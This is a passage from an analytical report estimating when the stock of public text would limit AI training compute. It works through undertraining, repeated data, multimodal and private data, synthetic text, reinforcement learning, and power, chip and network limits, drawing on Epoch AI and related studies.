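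| Compute, as a multiple of the ceiling | Parameters, fixed text | Tokens per parameter | Drop in loss, fixed text | Drop in loss, unlimited text | Share kept | Equivalent compute with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 trillion | 2 | 0.0063 | 0.0070 | 89 percent | 7.5 times |
| 100 | 2,000 trillion | 0.2 | 0.0091 | 0.0117 | 78 percent | 25 times |
| 1,000 | 20,000 trillion | 0.02 | 0.0104 | 0.0148 | 70 percent | 47 times |
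| Infinite | Infinite | 0 | 0.0114 | 0.0209 | 55 percent | 84 times |

A tenfold overshoot is not very unusual, since it means 2 tokens per parameter, about the same as GPT-3 had in 2020. A developer who starts from the fit's own best ratio of about 14 tokens per parameter keeps slightly smaller shares, 84 percent with ten times the compute and 73 percent with a hundred times.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with a fixed dataset of 300 trillion tokens, undertraining can provide gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before they level off. The refitted constants give a roughly similar result. With them, an infinitely large model would match a run with 84 times the ceiling's compute, or 56 times if the starting point is 14 tokens per parameter. This is because the size and text terms are nearly equal at the ceiling, so an infinitely large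 model removes about half of the avoidable loss. With unlimited text and exponents near 0.35, the same reduction takes about 2^(2/0.35), or 50, times the compute.

The estimate's two orders of magnitude describe the quality of the best possible model, not the compute needed to train it. A developer who spends a hundred times the ceiling's compute gets the equivalent of 25 times.

Epoch AI is more optimistic in a note to its August 2024 study, which suggests that developers could undertrain by a factor of up to 3,000 while the loss gradient falls only tenfold compared with compute-optimal scaling. But under the refitted law, a model 3,000 times larger has gained 94 percent of the improvement that size can give, so even a decent slope at that point can lead to little further improvement.

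An undertrained model also needs more compute and memory to run. A model with 200 trillion parameters needs ten times as much compute for every token it generates as the model at the ceiling. In a 16-bit format, a single copy would fill the memory of about 2,800 Nvidia H200 chips.

### Will larger models overfit?

The loss law behind these figures comes from much smaller runs, which used at most 500 billion tokens according to Besiroglu and colleagues. The model with 200 trillion parameters is 12,500 times the size of the largest model in those runs, and its dataset is 800 times the size of their largest dataset.

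The predicted gains are also smaller than the law's errors. When Videau and colleagues fitted the usual law to one set of runs, its average error was 0.77 percent within the fitted range and 1.48 percent for larger models. On a loss of 1.84, an error of 1.48 percent is 0.027, more than twice the largest gain that size alone can bring. The shares kept are probably more reliable than the losses, because the lowest possible loss, which is uncertain, cancels out of them.

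Repetition is a more serious objection, because the ceiling is based on about four passes over 100 trillion unique tokens, and larger models overfit repeated text sooner. Lovelace and colleagues' simplest proposed law, with ordinary weight decay, predicts that going from 20 trillion to 200 trillion parameters raises the penalty for repetition from about 0.015 to 0.15. The gain from the larger model is only 0.006. The law is unreliable at this scale, but it suggests that a developer should make fewer passes as the model grows.

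Under the loss law, a developer who avoided repetition and used the ceiling's compute for a single pass over 100 trillion tokens would train a model with 80 trillion parameters. Its loss would be only 0.002 higher than that of the published ceiling run. With ten times the compute, a single pass would bring the loss only 0.002 below the ceiling run's, less than a third of the gain in the table. Most of the benefit of a tenfold overshoot therefore depends on large models tolerating about four passes over the same text.

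Kim and colleagues came closest to testing a large overshoot. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on only 200 million unique tokens. The largest had 0.14 unique tokens per parameter, 140 times lower than the usual ratio. With ordinary settings, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million, even though they had tuned the number of passes for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best strength for the larger models was over 30 times the usual value, and the loss fell steadily as model size increased to 1.4 billion parameters.

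Undertraining can work far beyond the usual ratio if the developer regularises strongly, but in these small runs the gains shrank faster than the loss law predicts. In the fitted curve, going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters removed nine-tenths of the remaining gap to the limit, while the refitted Chinchilla law predicts a little over half. If large runs behave the same way, there may be little left to gain after the first tenfold increase in size.

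Ensembling extends the gains but takes far more compute. Kim and colleagues combined five models of 1.4 billion parameters and reached a loss that their baseline would need 3.75 times as much text to match. If each model made 16 passes, as their rule for ensembles implies, training all five took about 1.3e20 FLOP. If compute grows as the square of the text, doing the same with 100 trillion unique tokens would take 3e31 FLOP, about 700 times the published ceiling.

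Better tuning might reduce these drawbacks. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) criticises earlier recommendations for text-limited training, including those of Lovelace and colleagues, for using the same training settings at every model size. This makes the recommended runs worse than they need to be.

### Images, video and audio

A developer who runs short of text could train on other kinds of data. Epoch AI's August 2024 study already includes images, video and audio in its data limit of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP for 2030.

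The study gives two slightly different token ranges for this estimate. One runs from 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens (a quadrillion is 1,000 trillion), and the other from 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the first range gives 4.8e28 to 1.2e32 FLOP, and the second gives 6.1e28 to 1.6e32, which matches the published limits.

That range is wide mostly because it is hard to compare images with text. Epoch AI estimated that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Its central guess is 22 text tokens for each image or second of video, based on a very compact image encoding, but the plausible range for this figure is 2 to 290.

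| Data | Tokens | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, August 2024 study | 500 trillion | 7.5e28 |
| With images and video, 2 tokens each | 540 trillion | 8.7e28 |
| With images and video, 22 tokens each | 940 trillion | 2.7e29 |
| With images and video, 290 tokens each | 6,300 trillion | 1.2e31 |

The central guess raises the ceiling 3.5 times, but Epoch AI says that images and video might each contribute as much as text, which could make runs ten times larger. Matching text would take about 500 trillion tokens from each. The study's 10 trillion images, at 22 tokens per image, supply only 220 trillion, so the tenfold figure is too high for its own inputs.

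Audio adds little, at 50 to 100 trillion tokens, and transcribed speech would add even less. If every second of those 10 trillion seconds of video contained speech, at three tokens a second, the transcripts would total 30 trillion tokens before filtering.

The amount of video is uncertain too. Two months earlier, Villalobos and colleagues had estimated that there were 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, about six times the later figure for video. Even so, they concluded that the stock of images and video was too small to prevent a data bottleneck.

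All of these ceilings depend on a token of video being worth as much as a token of prose, which is doubtful for a model used mainly for reading, writing and reasoning. Epoch AI notes that research on transfer between kinds of data is scarce, and that images and video may not improve reasoning much. In the multimodal models it lists, images make up 10 to 40 percent of the training data. If developers kept to those proportions, 500 trillion tokens of text would support a dataset of 560 to 830 trillion tokens, and the ceiling would rise by a factor of only 1.2 to 2.8. That increase seems more realistic than the top of the published range.

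Scientific data wouldn't take a training run far past the ceiling. Villalobos and colleagues mention that genomics produces millions of terabytes a year, but Epoch AI points out that most genetic sequences are nearly identical. It expects only tens of trillions of tokens to remain once the near-duplicates are removed.

### Private and commissioned text

Private text is a larger reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging apps such as WhatsApp each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding a high estimate of the indexed web brings the raw stock to 3 quadrillion. With no discount for quality and no credit for repetition, that stock gives a ceiling of

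0.3 × (3e15)² = 2.7e30 FLOP

or more than 50 times the published one. This would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because datasets grow so quickly.

Few developers could use much of this text. Villalobos and colleagues consider training on private messages a grave violation of privacy that would probably face legal challenges. They also expect social media posts to be of lower quality than web pages. Because rival companies control the platforms, no single developer is likely to get all of the text. Access to a tenth of the private text would roughly double the ceiling, assuming it was as useful as web text.

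Developers could also pay people to write, but Villalobos and colleagues judged this uneconomical. They calculated that ten million full-time typists would produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

Seventy trillion words are about 88 trillion tokens, which would nearly double the stock of 100 trillion unique tokens. With the same fourfold gain from repetition, the ceiling would rise to about 1.7e29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for a run of about that size would cost $200 billion, so the wages and the chips would cost similar amounts. However, nobody can compose useful text at typing speed all day, so the real output would be far smaller. The chips could also be used for later runs.

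### Synthetic text

The supply of AI-generated text isn't fixed, but producing it takes compute. Epoch AI estimated that relying on it might double the compute needed. The estimate assumes that an existing model with N parameters generates text for a new model trained with ten times as much compute. The new model has √10 times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes 6 × √10 × N, or about 19N FLOP.

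Generating a token with an N-parameter model normally takes 2N FLOP. To be useful for training, though, the text should be as good as the output of a model trained with ten times the compute. Earlier work by Epoch AI suggested that a model can reach that quality by reasoning step by step, which takes about ten times as much compute per answer. Each useful token would then take about 20N FLOP to generate, the same order of magnitude as training on it.

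That result assumes that the new model trains on every generated token exactly once. If the model makes four passes over the synthetic text, generation adds only about a quarter to the training compute. If it makes one pass but a checker rejects nine out of ten outputs, generation takes ten times as much compute as training.

Even with perfect synthetic text, a developer with less than about 20 times the ceiling's compute would do better to undertrain on human text alone. Suppose the developer has ten times the ceiling's compute and generates only the tokens missing from the human stock. Generating them leaves enough compute for a compute-optimal run 6.2 times the size of the ceiling run, while undertraining is equivalent to a compute-optimal run 7.5 times the size. At 100 times the ceiling's compute, synthetic text is the better option, equivalent to a run 52 times the size, compared with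 25 times for undertraining.

It is still uncertain whether synthetic text can be that good. Villalobos and colleagues found mixed evidence in 2024. Synthetic text worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where a program can check the answer, but repeated training on a model's own output could make later models worse and their writing more uniform. Epoch AI called its cost estimate very speculative and noted that the benefit of extra compute per answer usually levels off after one or two orders of magnitude.

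A later experiment by Kim and colleagues had more encouraging results. They trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the real and generated text together. The new model outperformed the first and roughly matched the estimated limit for a single, infinitely large regularised model trained on the real text alone. Mixing in the real text was necessary to avoid the decline seen in earlier studies. The first model was trained only on those 200 million tokens, so the gain came from getting more out of the same text.

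### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task. A program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model learns from its own attempts instead of from a stock of human writing, so the data ceiling doesn't apply to the compute used this way. The developer still needs tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts.

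Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the compute into three parts: generating attempts, updating the model and scoring. Undertraining has another disadvantage here, because a larger model uses more compute per token and the same budget allows fewer attempts or fewer updates. With ten times the parameters, each attempt takes ten times the compute.

Reinforcement learning still depends on pre-training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares reinforcement learning runs that started from different points in pre-training and had equal total compute. With small budgets, it was best to use almost all the compute for pre-training, because reinforcement learning couldn't make up for a weak starting model. As the budget grew, additional pre-training helped less. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute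 for reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent.

The best share of compute for reinforcement learning may not keep rising. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) models the whole training process mathematically. In its model, pre-training always gets the largest share, and the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget and then falls. The experiment may have covered only the rising part. But neither result assumes that text runs out. A shortage of text would make extra pre-training less valuable, which should raise the best share for reinforcement learning.

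Developers of the largest models don't publish the share of training compute they use for reinforcement learning. If it were 32 percent, a run with pre-training at the ceiling would use 7.1e28 FLOP in total. Of the 1e27 FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra, about 6.8e26 would then be pre-training, and the ceiling would be about 70 times that amount.

Reinforcement learning could absorb a much larger budget only by taking up most of it. A developer who stopped pre-training at 4.8e28 FLOP and had a total budget of 2e29 FLOP would need to put 76 percent of the total into reinforcement learning, more than twice the highest share in the experiment.

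### Power, chips and networks

The text limit matters only if developers can get enough compute to reach it. The run of 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 6 gigawatts, after allowing for more efficient chips and longer training. At the same rate, a run at the text ceiling would need about 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts would likely be possible by 2030, so one site could probably power a run at the ceiling. Chips look less restrictive, since the median projection for 2030 would allow a run of 9e29 FLOP, almost 20 times the text ceiling.

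Networks might be a tighter limit than text. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts the largest run that developers could complete efficiently in three months at 2e28 FLOP, less than half the text ceiling. A larger run needs more chips to finish in the same time. Each chip then handles smaller pieces of each calculation, and the time spent on arithmetic shrinks faster than the time spent moving data. Past 2e28 FLOP, chips would spend more time moving data than calculating. Newer chips don't necessarily help. The H100 calculates faster than its predecessor, the A100, but its largest efficient run is smaller because its memory and network connections haven't improved as much.

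A developer can exceed this limit by accepting less efficient use of the chips. A run longer than three months would also need fewer chips at once. The limit depends most on the batch size, which is the number of tokens that the chips process together before each update to the model. Larger batches mean fewer updates. Epoch AI raised the limit from 2e28 to about 3e30 FLOP, far above the text ceiling, based on a newer finding about how quickly batches can grow.

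Latency also sets a hard limit, called the latency wall. Epoch AI found that a three-month run could train a model with at most 400 trillion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 2e31 FLOP. These figures are for a run with 120 layers, 9 microseconds of delay per step and batches of 4 million tokens.

Undertraining would relax this wall, since training on less text takes fewer updates. Epoch AI dismissed it as a solution because it uses compute less efficiently, but a developer who has run out of text would be undertraining anyway. With the same figures, 400 trillion tokens take 100 million updates, and a three-month run has 18 times as much time for each update as the delays require. That margin shrinks as models get deeper, but not as they get wider.

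### Would text run out first?

Compute has grown about as fast as expected since these estimates. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs used around 5e25 FLOP and that their compute was growing fourfold a year, which implies about 9e26 by September 2026. The outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 1e27, although that includes post-training.

Growth in training compute may slow soon. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training their largest models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods would overtake them. On current trends, training times would reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and the number of chips grew no faster than before, compute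 would grow about 2.9 times a year instead of four.

The next table starts from 1e27 FLOP in September 2026 and shows when the largest run would reach each level.

| Level | Compute (FLOP) | Growth of 4 times a year | Growth of 2.9 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data movement becomes inefficient, slow batch growth | 2e28 | Late 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Text ceiling | 4.8e28 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2030 |
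| Largest run feasible by 2030 | 2e29 | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2031 |

On these central estimates, a dense model trained only on public text would run short of text before power or chips, though possibly after data movement became a problem. A sparse model, with a ceiling of about 8e27 FLOP, would run short of text before power, chips or data movement became a limit. But the ranges overlap a good deal. The low end for power in 2030 is 2e28 FLOP, which is below the dense model's text ceiling.

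A shortage of text would make little difference to a training run of 2e29 FLOP. With 400 trillion effective tokens, a developer could use that compute to train a model with about 83 trillion parameters. Under the refitted loss law, its improvement over a model trained at the ceiling would be 95 percent of what unlimited text would allow, and only about 7 percent of the compute would be wasted. Power or chips would then stop the growth of training runs before the lack of text had much effect on their results.

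If the stock is only 100 trillion effective tokens, the low end of the published interval, a run of 2e29 FLOP would be 67 times the ceiling. It would perform only as well as a compute-optimal run of about 6e28 FLOP, so more than two-thirds of its compute would be wasted.
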